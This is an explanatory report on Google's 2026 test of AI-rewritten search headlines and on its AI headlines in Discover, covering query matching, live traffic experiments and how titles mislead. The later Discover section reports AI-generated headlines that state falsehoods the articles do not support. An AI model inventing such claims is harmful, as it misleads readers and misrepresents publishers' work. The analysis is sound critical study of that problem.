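On 20 March 2026, The Verge, an American technology news site, reported that Google had begun replacing some headlines in its search results with AI-written ones. Sean Hollister, a senior editor there, drew on emails from Google and on what his colleagues had seen happen to their own articles. Most of the other coverage repeated his examples, so outsiders know about the test largely from his article and a statement Google gave Columbia Journalism Review in April.

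### What the staff saw and what Google confirmed

Hollister wrote that over "the past few months" several staff members had found titles on their articles that nobody at the site had written. The titles didn't follow the site's editorial style, and nothing on the results page showed that Google had changed them. The test, or some version of it, must therefore have started well before Google confirmed it in March. Hollister also wrote that the altered headlines seemed to be "few and far between".

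Google spokespeople Jennifer Kutz, Mallory De Leon and Ned Adriance confirmed to The Verge that the test used generative AI. They called it "small" and "narrow" and said that Google hadn't approved it for a fuller launch, but they wouldn't say how small it was. "Small" could mean few users, searches, pages or countries, and at Google's size any of these could still involve a great many altered titles.

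The test wasn't limited to news. Adriance said that Google was looking at how to improve titles "horizontally", presumably meaning across all kinds of website. Nobody seems to have published an example from outside journalism, perhaps only because news editors check how their headlines appear in search and can publish an article when something is wrong. The owner of a small business might never notice that Google had changed the title shown for their home page.

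Google described the test as one of the "tens of thousands of live traffic experiments" it runs on Search. Columbia Journalism Review later gave that figure as a yearly total. In a live traffic experiment, a company shows some real users a changed version of a product and compares their behaviour with that of people who see the usual version. Two people can therefore search for the same article at the same moment and see different titles.

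That makes the test hard to check from outside. heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) describes a search from Germany at 12:33 pm on 22 March, two days after Hollister's report, for the two articles whose altered titles he had quoted. Google returned both with their original headlines. heise online suggested that Google might be showing the new titles only in certain regions or to certain users.

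Other explanations fit just as well. If the titles depended on the query, the German search may have used different words from those that produced the altered titles. Google could also have withdrawn the two titles, or ended the test, after the report came out. A single search isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. It does show that Google wasn't giving everyone the new titles on 22 March, as one would expect in a small test.

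Hollister's article discloses that Vox Media, The Verge's parent company, is suing Google for damages over Google's illegal monopoly in advertising technology. The lawsuit is a reason to be careful with his stronger judgements, such as "This is not normal". It matters much less for the basic facts, because named Google spokespeople confirmed them and Google later described the test in similar terms to a different publication.

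### A headline cut to five words

The first of the two examples is a review of Cluely, an AI product that its makers advertised with the phrase "cheat on everything". The headline began "I used the 'cheat on everything' AI tool" and continued "and it didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened it to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" in its results. Hollister complained that the short version almost sounded like an endorsement of a product the site doesn't recommend.

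Google's title keeps five consecutive words of the sixteen-word original headline, leaving out the first three and the last eight. The only other difference is the capital C. Truncating a headline this way doesn't require a language model. Hollister wrote that Google normally changes news headlines by "lopping off the beginning or end", and in this case Google cut both.

Google cut an unusually large part of the headline, though. At 80 characters, the full headline was probably too wide for a desktop results page, so Google would have had a reason to shorten it. But the new title has only 29 characters, about half the length NPR recommends for a search headline. If the software had only shortened the headline to fit, it could have kept the beginning and continued well past "AI tool". It seems to have selected the part that named the subject. That doesn't prove that a language model was involved,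 since Google said in August 2021 that its software could pick out the most relevant portion of a long title.

heise online wrote that Google had admitted changing both headlines with AI. The remarks quoted in The Verge are less specific. They confirm that the test used generative AI, but none of them is about this title. Hollister also showed two recent headlines that Google had shortened in the ordinary way, and he didn't explain how he knew that the Cluely title belonged to the AI test and those two didn't. He may have had good grounds, since he was in touch with Google about the changes. From the wording alone, however, nobody could tell.

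### A title made out of a subheading

The second example is better evidence. In August 2024, Tom Warren, a senior correspondent at the site, wrote about Microsoft's plans to rename several of its Copilot AI assistants. Google replaced the headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again".

Of the new title's seven words, only "Copilot" appears in the original headline, so cutting words from the headline could not have produced the title. Search Engine Journal reported that the article never used the title's phrasing, and concluded that generative AI was creating new text. Hollister wrote that an AI had created the title "out of whole cloth".

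Google's title may have come from the article itself. Warren's *Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible* has a one-sentence subheading directly beneath the headline that contains every word of Google's title. It begins "The marketing teams are at it again" and continues with a warning to prepare for "some confounding Copilot changes".

| Part of Google's title | Where the words are in the subheading |
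|---|---|
| Copilot Changes | The last two words |
| Marketing Teams | The second and third words, after "The" |
| at it Again | The fifth, sixth and seventh words, after "are" |

Google's title uses seven of the subheading's fourteen words. It puts the end of the sentence first, adds a colon, drops "The" and "are" as a headline writer might, and capitalises most of the remaining words. *Search Engine Journal* was right that the finished phrase appears nowhere in the article, and nobody at The Verge wrote or approved it. But "out of whole cloth" is an exaggeration, because the words appear in one prominent sentence of the article and the joke about the marketing teams was The Verge's own.

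The subheading also explains why Google's title doesn't mention Microsoft, which leaves searchers to work out whose marketing teams are at it again. Warren's subheading doesn't mention the company either, but readers see it directly below the original headline, which names Microsoft twice. Google reused the subheading's words in a title that has no headline above it.

### Written from the page without quoting it

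In April, Google told *Columbia Journalism Review* that in this case it had used a large language model to generate a headline from text on the article page. *Search Engine Journal* reported that the phrasing wasn't in the article. Both accounts are accurate, because a language model can draw on a text without quoting it.

A language model writes its output one word, or part of a word, at a time, estimating at each step what is likely to come next given the input and what it has written so far. If the input is an article and an instruction to write a title for it, the article strongly influences those estimates, so its names and phrases tend to reappear in the title. But this basic process doesn't force the model to repeat a phrase exactly, and the output doesn't include a record of where each word came from.

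A title generated from text on the page can therefore repeat that text, rearrange its words or add an expression that isn't in it, like "Council Pulls the Plug" in the swimming pool example. The Copilot title rearranges words from the source and adds only punctuation and capitals.

A program without a language model could, in principle, have done the same thing. In the examples that Google published in 2021, its software put a season number in front of a television show's name and shortened a toy shop's long title to "Stuffed animals". It could already move a phrase to the front, drop words from the middle and add punctuation. The Copilot title seems new in combining these changes and applying them to an ordinary sentence rather than a heading or a title. The wording of the two examples wouldn't have been enough to show that Google had started using a language model, but Google has confirmed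 that it did.

Neither The Verge nor Columbia Journalism Review reports which model Google used, what instructions it received, or whether it read the whole page or only selected parts. A model told to use only words from the page is much more limited than one told to write an attractive headline, and the Copilot title is consistent with either instruction. Google may also have checked the titles afterwards and rejected any whose words weren't on the page. Any of these arrangements could have produced the Cluely title too.

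### A launch without a generative model

De Leon, speaking for Google, told The Verge that if the company did launch something based on the experiment, "it would not be using a generative model", and Google would not be creating headlines with generative AI. *Search Engine Journal* reported this less firmly, saying a launch "may not" use generative AI. Google didn't explain how it would replace headlines without such a model, so any explanation is inference.

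The language model was most likely a prototype. Google said it wanted titles that better matched people's queries, and a language model can produce them quickly without a new selection system. If searchers responded well, engineers could look for a way to get similar results from existing text. The Copilot subheading shows why this shortcut might be tempting. It mentions the marketing teams and the changes to Copilot at opposite ends of the sentence, so a program that could pick only one passage would have to leave one of them out.

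This reading fits Google's description of the general idea, which was to "identify content on a page" that would make a useful title. That sounds more like selecting than writing. Heise online understood it in much the same way, explaining that Google had used AI to look for content on a website that might match a relevant search. However, a successful test of generated titles wouldn't show that selected ones worked equally well, and Google would have to run another experiment to find out.

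Google could also have collected the model's titles that searchers liked and used them to train a different kind of model, one that scores existing wordings but can't write its own. The internal documentation that leaked in 2024 mentions models for scoring title candidates, so Google may already have had a use for such data. There is no direct evidence that it did this.

The computation required is another possible reason to avoid a generative model. Google can't prepare a title in advance for every query somebody might type, so a model that wrote query-dependent titles would often have to write several at once while the searcher waited. But this evidently isn't prohibitive in every case, since Google has been testing a search tool called Web Guide, in which, according to Columbia Journalism Review, each result has an AI-generated description.

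It is also possible, though hard to reconcile with her statement, that De Leon was using "generative" in a narrow sense that excluded software that only rearranged the page's words. Google had just confirmed that the test used generative AI, the test had produced a title made entirely of rearranged words, and she was contrasting any future product with that test.

Finally, De Leon's remark may have been only reassurance, since it concerned a product that didn't exist and left Google free to change its mind. Hollister advised readers not to take much comfort from the word "experiment", because Google had used it for AI headlines in Google Discover about a month before it began calling them a feature. That precedent is a fair reason for suspicion, but De Leon said specifically how a launched version would work, beyond describing the test as small or early. A launch with AI-written headlines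 would have plainly contradicted her.

### The argument over whether this was new

Hollister called the change "not normal" because, he wrote, in 15 years of editing technology news and paying close attention to SEO, he had never seen Google overwrite a headline in search results with one it had written itself. He was used to two milder changes, in which Google sometimes cut off one end of a headline or showed a story's on-page headline instead of the one editors had written for search. He found the second change annoying, but far less so than the Copilot title.

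Ben Schoon of 9to5Google made the same distinction. He wrote that Google occasionally cuts off pieces of a title, but that it is "very abnormal" for Search to rewrite an entire headline on its own. John Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted several paragraphs of Hollister's report and placed Google in "totally-lost-the-plot territory", but added no evidence of his own.

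In Pixel Envy's *In a ‘Test’, Google Is Automatically Rewriting News Headlines in Its Search*, Nick Heer called the altered titles "extremely poor reflections" of the articles and did not defend them as good or normal. But he didn't understand why the practice was only now attracting attention, or how it "meaningfully differs from what Google has been doing all along". He thought the larger problem was that search results have often misrepresented the pages they link to, while Google's plain design gives the impression of a neutral directory.

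Pixel Envy supports the point by linking to a finding that Google changed 76% of title elements in early 2025. That figure is weak evidence because it counts a dropped brand name the same as a wholly new title. The strange titles of August 2021 are better evidence for Heer's point. People found illness pages retitled as vaccination pages, headlines shortened in ways that changed their meaning, and capital letters that matched nothing in the page's code.

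There is no reason to doubt Hollister's account, but it covers only what he had seen happen to news headlines. Owners of other kinds of website had already complained in 2021 about titles they hadn't written.

*Search Engine Journal* contrasted the older "rule-based systems", which took titles from elements on the page, with generative AI, which created new text. The distinction is real, since a language model can bring in words from outside the source unless its engineers prevent it, but it is less sharp than this description implies. The leaked documentation suggests that trained models already played some part in choosing titles, and the Copilot title was less new than it appeared.

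Hollister and Heer can therefore both be right, because they are comparing different things. Heer compares what searchers saw, and by that measure the two titles are not far from the worst of 2021. The Cluely title is a severe truncation, and the Copilot title is a reshuffled subheading. Hollister objects mainly to how Google made the titles. The new method is a substantial change because it greatly widens the range of what a title link could contain, though the examples don't show Google Search using much of that range. Hollister called the Search titles "downright tame" beside those in Discover, where Google's AI had produced plainly false headlines.

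Jessie Willms, who co-founded the newsletter *WTF Is SEO?*, told Columbia Journalism Review that Google has often changed how it presents content, and that newsrooms have adapted. In her view, the new elements are the extent to which Google repackages their work without involving them and its use of AI to summarise and market news. Her objection could therefore apply even to an accurately worded title.

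An article on Search Engine Roundtable agreed with Heer about the history but saw some good in the test, which its writer had read about secondhand on 9to5Google. The article said that many website owners leave out the title element or write dull or even irrelevant headlines, a problem the writer remembered from working at the website-building company Wix. For those pages, Google's title could be better. The writer also found AI "generally half decent" at the task, and wondered how many of the titles Google's AI was replacing had also been written by AI.

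The same writer made an exception for news, arguing that Google should leave those headlines to their authors, who are generally good at writing them. This distinction is sensible and resembles the 2021 argument over careful and careless titles. Nothing in Google's remarks suggests that the test made this distinction. Adriance said the test wasn't specific to news, but it included news, and both well-known examples are professionally written headlines with nothing missing.

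### Google's position in April

Columbia Journalism Review published its article on 16 April, after what it called a backlash from SEO experts, publications and critics. By then Google was describing the test in the past tense. "We ran a small experiment", a spokesperson said in a statement, to help people find relevant pages "by better matching titles to the query, when appropriate". Google in effect took Heer's side of the argument, beginning the statement by pointing out that it had used automated systems to generate titles and other parts of its results for many years, and describing the experiment as having a similar aim.

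Google also told the magazine that it had no plans to roll the feature out, but would run similar experiments in future. This goes a little further than its position in March, when its spokespeople said only that the test lacked approval for a fuller launch and left open the possibility of a version without generative AI. It isn't clear whether "the feature" meant only AI-written titles or any new system for matching titles to queries. Google's use of the past tense suggests that the test was over by mid-April, but it gave no start or end dates.

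As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a launch or a second test of AI-written title links. The nearest development concerns descriptions. On 23 October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overview Citation Cards With AI Summary Descriptions* that Google seemed to be testing or rolling out AI-written summaries on the small cards that link to an AI Overview's sources.

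## Google's stated aim of useful titles, query matching and engagement

In March 2026 Google told The Verge that its test was meant to find text on a page that could serve as "a useful and relevant title to a user's query". Google spokesperson Jennifer Kutz described the goal as "better matching titles to users' queries and facilitating engagement with web content". A month later Google told Columbia Journalism Review that it wanted to help people "find and visit relevant pages".

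Google's stated aim has three parts. A useful title describes what the page contains, whatever people searched for. A title that matches the query shows a particular searcher why the page is relevant, so the best title may differ from one searcher to the next. Google didn't define engagement, but it presumably includes clicking on the result and may include reading the page.

Usefulness, query matching and engagement usually go together, but not always. "Marsh Lane swimming pool to close in June" is a useful title for someone who searched for "council leisure cuts", though it shares no words with that query. A title that misdescribes a page can get more clicks than an accurate one.

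### Query matching before August 2021

Google was matching titles to queries at least 14 years before the test. In January 2012, Far said this was the reason for about half of all replacement titles. In a shorter post that Search Engine Roundtable reprinted the next day, he described it as a benefit to site owners, because their pages were "no longer constrained with having just the one title" for every query. Most of the other replacements fixed pages that had no title, an uninformative one such as "Home", or the same title as the rest of the site.

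In April 2014, Google engineer Matt Cutts again explained how Google chose titles, saying it looked for the one that would best "help a user assess whether that's what they're looking for". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts* (2014) lists his three criteria. A title should be fairly short, describe the page and ideally the site, and be relevant to the query. If the owner's title met all three, Google would often use it. If not, Google might take text from the page, from links to it, or from the Open Directory Project, a volunteer-edited catalogue of websites. Cutts advised owners to guess what people would type and write their titles accordingly.

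That is a more modest aim than engagement. A title that helps people assess a page will sometimes lead them to skip it.

By 2018 Google was giving site owners a fuller explanation. It said that people scan the results for the words they typed, and that a title tailored to the query "can increase the chances that they will click through". It warned that it might replace even "well-formulated, concise, descriptive titles" for this reason.

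### A fixed title for each page

The new system of August 2021 almost entirely stopped titles from changing with the query. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google wrote that this had sometimes happened before but "generally will no longer happen". It thought the new titles described pages better "regardless of the particular query". "Generally" allowed for exceptions, but Moz's data from that month suggests they were rare, since almost no page appeared under more than one title.

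John Mueller of Google later said that the title was easier to experiment with because it was "really static on a per page basis", Search Engine Journal's *How to Fix Google Title Tag Rewrites* reports. An owner could reword a title element, ask Google to revisit the page and look at the result, without repeating the check for every likely query.

The descriptions under the titles still changed with the query. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Snippet Descriptions Still Can Be Customized Based On Queries* (2021) includes an example from Mueller, in which searches for "fishing calendar" and "what's a good day to go fishing" returned the same page with the same title but different descriptions. This arrangement is sensible because the title identifies the page and the description shows why it suits the search. It also means that Google already had a way to show relevance without changing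 headlines.

Powis (2021) criticised the fixed titles in *What the heck is going on with Page Titles over at Google?!*, calling the loss of query matching "a giant leap backwards". He was writing for Wordtracker, which sells keyword research tools, and argued that the old system had mostly changed titles when this helped the site, because the owner's title was poor or didn't match the search. He also found the change odd at a time when Google was promoting BERT and MUM, language models meant to help Search understand what people wanted beyond the exact words they typed.

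Powis then guessed that Google might be starting to separate its results from the text that site owners wrote, and might eventually stop relying on that text. He pointed to Google's statement that MUM "not only understands language, but also generates it". Four and a half years later Google did test titles written by a language model, so the guess was a good one. But he had no evidence that Google was planning this in 2021, and the 2026 test also restored the query matching that he complained had been lost.

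### What remains in Google's documentation

On its current help page, Google tells site owners who find a changed title to check their page for known faults and, if there are none, to consider whether the new title is "a better fit for the query". This advice could be read as a return to query matching.

That advice is probably left over from the older system, because the 2018 page has almost the same sentence. Google has since removed the query from its stated goal but left it in the troubleshooting advice. In 2018 it said the goal of a title and description was to represent each result and "explain how it relates to the user's query". The matching sentence on today's page, which covers only titles, has no such clause. The advice still makes sense with fixed titles, since one fixed title can fit a given query better than another.

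There is little evidence that query matching had returned in practice before the test. John McAlpin, whose 2025 study found that Google changed 76% of titles, wrote in Search Engine Land that Google often modifies titles to suit what searchers want, especially when they are shopping. But in his data, Google added the page's main keyword to only 1.44% of commercial titles and removed it from 2.23%. He also used AI to identify each page's main keyword, which may differ from what the searcher typed. A better test would be to look up the same page under several queries and see whether its title changes.

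### Repairing a fault and fitting a query

Google's 2026 aim revives the one Far and Cutts described and differs from its emphasis in 2021. Its posts that year were mainly about defective titles, such as those with a missing product name or an old date. Google told site owners that if they corrected these, it might use their title elements again, and added in its September post, "That's really our preference, as well."

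Query matching gives Google a reason to change titles that have nothing wrong with them. A site owner can correct a defect on the page, but a poor match with a query arises only when somebody searches. If an article appears for a hundred different queries, no single title element can fit them all, so software could nearly always find a closer title for at least one of those searches.

The words "when appropriate" in Google's April statement suggest some limit, but Google didn't explain it. The natural reading is that the same page could have several titles during the test, though Google didn't say so outright. Google could also have improved how well titles matched queries on average by giving each page one new title based on its most common query.

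### One article, three searches

Suppose the *Harbour Gazette*'s article on the swimming pool reports the council's vote, explains how parents can claim back fees for cancelled lessons, and ends with a timetable for the pool's last few weeks. Three people find it through different searches, and Google shows each of them a title matched to their search.

| Query | Possible title link | What the searcher gains | What the title hides |
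|---|---|---|---|
| marsh lane pool closing | Marsh Lane swimming pool to close in June after council vote | The main news, with the date and who decided | The advice on refunds and the timetable |
| marsh lane swimming lesson refund | How to claim back lesson fees | A sign that the article covers refunds | Which pool it is, and that the pool is closing |
| marsh lane pool opening times | Marsh Lane swimming pool opening times | A sign that the article has a timetable | That the timetable runs out in June |

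Query matching works best for the parent who wants a refund. The *Gazette*'s title doesn't indicate that the article deals with fees, so the parent could easily scroll past it. But the replacement doesn't mention Marsh Lane or the closure, so it could be the title of an official refunds page for any pool in the country.

The third title repeats the query almost word for word and is the worst of the three. Someone planning to swim every week would learn from the *Gazette*'s title, without clicking, that the pool is about to close. The third title leaves out the closure. It is accurate, since the article contains opening times, and would probably attract more clicks from people who typed that query.

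Google could make the first two titles by selecting text from the title element and a subheading. It could make the third by either method, depending on whether the timetable has a heading with those words.

### The case for changing titles

Google hasn't set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but its statements since 2012 amount to roughly this:

1. People use titles to decide which results to open.
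2. A title closer to the query shows more clearly why a page is relevant.
3. Titles that show relevance more clearly bring pages more useful visits.
4. Google should therefore adjust titles to fit the query.

The claim that people choose search results by their titles has good support, including the eye-tracking studies described earlier. But this reliance on titles also makes misleading ones more harmful.

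Closeness to the query is a less reliable guide. A title that matches the query can reveal something the owner's title leaves out, as in the refund example, but repeating a searcher's words can also hide the fact they most need, as in the opening-times example. A title can even match a query perfectly because it repeats the searcher's misunderstanding, which the original headline would have corrected.

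Ben Schoon of 9to5Google thought that query matching might sound good at first but "almost defeats the purpose of the way Search works". He didn't elaborate, but one possible concern is that people compare titles to choose between pages, and query matching could make the titles too similar. If ten pages about the pool all had titles adjusted to "marsh lane pool opening times", the leisure centre's timetable, a news report and an old forum post might look much the same. The list would then be less helpful, even though each title matched the query better.

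The two titles from The Verge are hard to judge by this standard because Sean Hollister's article doesn't give the queries that produced them. "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again" would match the query "copilot changes" more closely than the original headline does. For "microsoft copilot rebranding", the original is better because it contains all three words and Google's title contains only one. "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" would suit someone who remembered the product's slogan but not its name, but it omits the reviewer's verdict, which is probably the most useful part of the original headline.

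Whether clearer relevance leads to more useful visits depends on what counts as useful. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Far's claim that the alternative titles increased, "on average", the share of people who clicked, which he explained to site owners as "more traffic for you". That average can rise even if many individual titles get worse. Results on the same page also compete for clicks. If a new title persuades somebody to open the *Gazette*'s article instead of the leisure centre's timetable, the *Gazette* gains a visit, but the leisure centre loses one and the searcher may be worse off. Websites as a group would gain only if people opened more results in total, or opened ones they would otherwise have missed.

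Even if all of this held for the average page, it would justify adjusting every title only if Google's software could always write or choose a better one. That is easy to believe for a page called "Home", but much less obvious for an article whose editor has read the whole story and written a separate headline for search. Google knows the query, which the editor could only guess at, but the editor knows what matters in the story. A cautious system would change a title only when the new wording was much more relevant and kept the main point. Google may have meant something like this by "when appropriate".

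### How a live traffic experiment works

Google can test some of these claims directly by running a live traffic experiment on a small random share of its users, which Mueller put at about 1% in remarks reported by Search Engine Roundtable. Google says on its blog that it checks whether people click on a new feature or scroll past it, and whether the feature makes the page load more slowly. Engineers and data scientists then review the results, and Google says it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people.

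Google hasn't described how it set up the title test, but a sound design would have these steps:

1. Assign users or searches at random to the usual titles or the new ones.
2. For both groups, record every search in which the two systems would produce different titles.
3. Show each group its own version, and keep the order of the results the same.
4. Compare the two groups' behaviour on the recorded searches only.

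The second step matters because the altered titles were apparently rare. Suppose only one search in 200 contained a changed title, and clicks on those searches rose by 10%. Across all searches, the increase would be 0.05%, which could easily be lost in ordinary variation. InfoQ's *Inside Google's System for Coordinated A/B Testing Across Its Global Service Fleet* describes how Google deals with a similar problem when it tests changes to its computing infrastructure. Its system logs who encountered a change, so analysts can separate those people from others who were assigned to it but never encountered it. The system also keeps each user in the same group over time. If the title test worked this way, one colleague could have kept seeing rewritten titles for weeks while another saw none.

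Random assignment makes this kind of test much stronger than comparing clicks before and after a change. If the two groups differ only in the titles they see, a difference in clicks too large to be chance must come from the titles. The 2021 complaints about lost traffic lacked this kind of evidence.

### Clicks and satisfaction

Even a well-designed experiment can identify the wrong title as better if it counts only clicks. These invented figures compare the *Gazette*'s original title with the matched one for people who searched for the pool's opening times.

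| | Original title | Matched title |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks on the article | 600 | 720 |
| Visitors who soon return to the results | 120 | 300 |
| Visitors who don't | 480 | 420 |

The matched title brings 20% more clicks, but far more of its visitors go straight back to the results, perhaps because they wanted the leisure centre's own timetable. The number who stay falls by 12.5%. The choice of title therefore depends on whether an analyst judges by clicks (second row) or by visitors who stay (last row).

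Quick returns are therefore a better guide than clicks alone, especially when the searcher then opens another result or rewords the query. But they can also mislead. Someone who wanted only the date of the closure might find it in five seconds and go back to the results satisfied. Another visitor might spend several minutes looking for information that the article doesn't contain. Someone who learns from the original title that the pool is closing and doesn't click has got what they needed, but the experiment would record no engagement.

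Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking people. Google could ask a sample of searchers, after their visits, whether the page was what the title had led them to expect. It could also have trained assessors read each article and judge whether the new title represented it fairly. Using assessors is slower and more expensive than counting clicks, but they can catch errors that searchers wouldn't notice. For example, a reader who saw "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" and scrolled past might get the wrong idea of the review without their behaviour showing it.

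Damage to a publisher's reputation is even harder to measure. If misleading titles gradually made people distrust the *Gazette*, the effect might appear only after months, and many of those people would never know that Google had written the titles.

### What the published evidence can settle

Google has not published the results of the 2026 test or the measures it used. "Engagement" suggests that it counted clicks, but it may also have used surveys, assessors or other measures. Google also gave no figures when it made claims in 2012 about clicks and in 2021 about searchers' preferences, or when it said that AI headlines in Discover do well for "user satisfaction".

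The absence of a launch doesn't show how the titles performed. In 2023 Google ran 16,871 live traffic experiments and made 4,781 launches, about three and a half experiments per launch, so tests commonly end without one. The new titles may have failed to improve engagement, or they may have improved it but cost too much to produce or caused more trouble with publishers than they were worth.

Outsiders can't easily measure how the wording of a title link affects clicks. SEO companies do run controlled tests, usually by dividing a site's similar pages into two groups, rewording the title elements in one and comparing the traffic. Semrush, for example, has tested making the title element match the H1. These split tests can help a site owner decide what to write, but they don't isolate the effect of the title link. Google also uses title elements in ranking, as Danny Sullivan confirmed in 2021,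 so a page with a new title element may gain clicks because it has moved up the results. Google may also show a different title from the one being tested. Isolating the effect would require showing different people different wording for the same page, query and position, and only Google can do that in its live results.

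## How selected and generated titles can mislead

A misleading title has at least one of three faults. *Omission* leaves out words essential to the meaning. *Misplacement* moves accurate words to a place where they are no longer accurate. *Invention* states something the article doesn't say. Software that selects existing text can produce the first two faults, and a language model can produce all three.

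The two known AI-written titles from Search are too few and too mild to show much about how titles can mislead. Better evidence comes from Google Discover, where journalists began collecting bad AI headlines in December 2025.

### Three wrong titles for one article

Suppose the *Harbour Gazette* follows up its swimming pool story with an article headed "Council denies Marsh Lane pool site will become flats". Further down, under the subheading "Site sold to developer", the article describes a pool in the next town that closed years ago.

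| Fault | Misleading title link | Where the words come from | Method that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Marsh Lane pool site will become flats | The headline, without its first two words | Selection or generation |
| Misplacement | Site sold to developer | The subheading about the other pool | Selection or generation |
| Invention | Council approves Marsh Lane flats | No passage in the article reports this | Generation |

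The title that lost two words is as false as the invented one, and plain truncation can produce it. Selected titles can therefore mislead even when a person wrote the words. But selection limits the possible mistakes, because software that copies whole phrases can only repeat what its sources contain. An editor can also usually find where a bad title came from by searching the page.

The errors of August 2021 fit this pattern. The title that called President Biden vice president was probably a misplacement. The headlines that changed meaning when Google shortened them were omissions, as was the Cluely title in the 2026 test, which left out the reviewer's verdict.

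The smaller the pieces of text that software can select, the more easily it can invent a claim rather than just misplace existing text. If it could pick single words from anywhere in the *Gazette*'s article, it could assemble "Council sold Marsh Lane site", a new claim made entirely of the article's words. This is much less likely when software moves whole phrases, as in Google's 2021 examples.

### Discover's AI headlines become a feature

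Discover appears when someone swipes right from the home screen of many Android phones. Google was testing AI summaries of articles there in mid-2025 and extended the test to headlines later that year, according to 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*. The wider press noticed on 2 December, when Hollister (2025) reported in *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* that Google was reducing stories to headlines of about four words.

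Google spokesperson Mallory De Leon told Hollister his screenshots showed "a small UI [user interface] experiment for a subset of Discover users". She said the design "changes the placement of existing headlines", which doesn't explain where the new headlines came from. She may have meant that the publishers' own headlines had moved further down, behind the AI text. Hollister took the word "experiment" as good news and thought enough backlash would probably stop it.

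On 23 January 2026, seven weeks after De Leon's remark about an experiment, Hollister (2026) reported in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* that Google now called the headlines part of a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". In the statement, Jennifer Kutz said that Google had launched the feature "last year", so the launch came at most four weeks after De Leon's remark, and possibly before it.

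Reader satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, because someone who believes a false headline has no reason to be dissatisfied. People may also put up with errors they know about. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes research in which people who got news from chatbots and AI summaries seemed to prefer them to opening individual stories, although they knew the answers were imperfect.

Google has since expanded its use of AI in Discover. In June, *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the feed appeared to be grouping publishers' related stories under a prominent AI summary. In September, *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) described a test of a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview instead of the publisher's page.

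### Google's explanation that the headlines name topics

Kutz also said that the AI headline "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline". According to Google, it names a "trending topic" covered by several sites and reflects information from all of them.

Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains how to tell trending topics from ordinary Discover cards. An ordinary card shows one outlet's name and a Follow button. A trending topic has no Follow button and shows up to three outlets' icons with a label such as "Android Authority +11". Tapping the AI headline opens an AI summary, and tapping the label opens a list of the articles with their original headlines. The large picture comes from the first outlet named, and tapping it opens that outlet's article, so a reader can go straight from Google's headline to an article whose writer never saw that headline.

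The explanation is partly convincing, because a headline that covers twelve articles can't match each of them closely, and calling it false because one of the twelve left something out would be unfair. But Columbia Journalism Review found that the supposed topics often link to just one story. A headline can also be wrong about the topic as well as the article, so it makes sense to check the best-known examples against both.

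### Four headlines checked against their articles

| Story | What the linked article reported | Google's headline | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign drones | The American ban had not been dropped | US reverses foreign drone ban | Invention |
| Steam Machine | The maker had ruled out console-style pricing but named no price | Steam Machine price revealed | Invention |
| Baldur's Gate 3 | Players can recruit invincible child characters in a video game | BG3 players exploit children | Omission |
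| Qi2 charger | The faster type of charger isn't worth paying extra for | Qi2 slows older Pixels | Invention, perhaps by way of misplacement |

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, added all foreign-made drones to a list of equipment it restricts for national security reasons. The next month the Commerce Department withdrew a separate proposal against Chinese drones. Some headlines about the withdrawal gave the impression that the government had changed its mind, but *Headlines on Chinese Drones May Mislead* (McNabb, 2026) explained that the FCC's restrictions still stood.

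PCMag ran an article by Jim Fisher to clear up the same confusion. In the passage Hollister reproduces, Fisher asks whether the ban had really been dropped and answers "No". But in the AI headline above the article, Google said that the US had reversed the ban.

The wording of Google's headline may have come from another article. On 7 January the FCC (2026) exempted drones approved by the Department of War and those that met a "Buy America" standard. Daleo's *FCC Partially Reverses Foreign Drone Ban* reported this in the aviation magazine *FLYING*. The full headline ended with "But Not For DJI", referring to the Chinese company whose drones many American operators use. Without "Partially" and that ending, it is almost exactly Google's headline. Nobody has shown that Google's system used this article. If it did, it dropped key words from *FLYING*'s headline and attached to PCMag's article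 a claim that PCMag's headline did not make. Either way, Google's headline was factually wrong, because DJI was still banned.

Selection could also have produced a misleading title here. Fisher's question contains the words "the drone ban was dropped", and a title made of those words would have stated the claim he was denying.

Orland (2025) reported for Ars Technica that Valve, a video game company, wouldn't subsidise its new living-room computer the way console makers do. The headline began "Valve's Steam Machine looks like a console" and ended "don't expect it to be priced like one". Notebookcheck covered the same interview and noted that Valve's staff had given no price.

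"Steam Machine price revealed" therefore misrepresented both the article and the wider coverage, so Google's account of trending topics doesn't justify it. On 26 December Discover showed a claim that price details had emerged, which Hollister says was also untrue. Valve was still reconsidering the price in February because parts had become more expensive, according to Ars Technica's *Why $700 could be a "death sentence" for the Steam Machine* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the machine's US price eventually started at $1,049.

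Valve had revealed something about its pricing, so "Steam Machine pricing approach revealed" would have been accurate and only slightly longer. That headline has five words, and Google's headlines in December rarely had more than four. The limit may have contributed to the error, but it doesn't excuse it.

The false headline also went against Google's own advice. In PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours*, an affected journalist complains that Google tells sites not to put "release date revealed" above articles that reveal no release date. The Decoder likewise says that Google is breaking Discover's written rules against clickbait.

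The title "BG3 players exploit children" referred to a PC Gamer article about the fantasy game Baldur's Gate 3. The article explains how players can use two spells to recruit child characters, who can't die and can attack without limit. PC Gamer's own headline began with the quote "Child labor is unbeatable" and continued, "Baldur's Gate 3 players discover how to build an army of unkillable kids", which it attributed to polymorph spells and German media laws.

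Google's version is defensible for readers who know that BG3 is a game, but others could take it for a report of real child abuse because it leaves out every sign that the children are imaginary. The article doesn't use the word "exploit", although gamers commonly use it for taking advantage of a quirk in a game's rules. *A Baldur's Gate 3 Fan Is Exploiting Child Labor Laws*, Robertson's TheGamer article about the same trick, does use the word.

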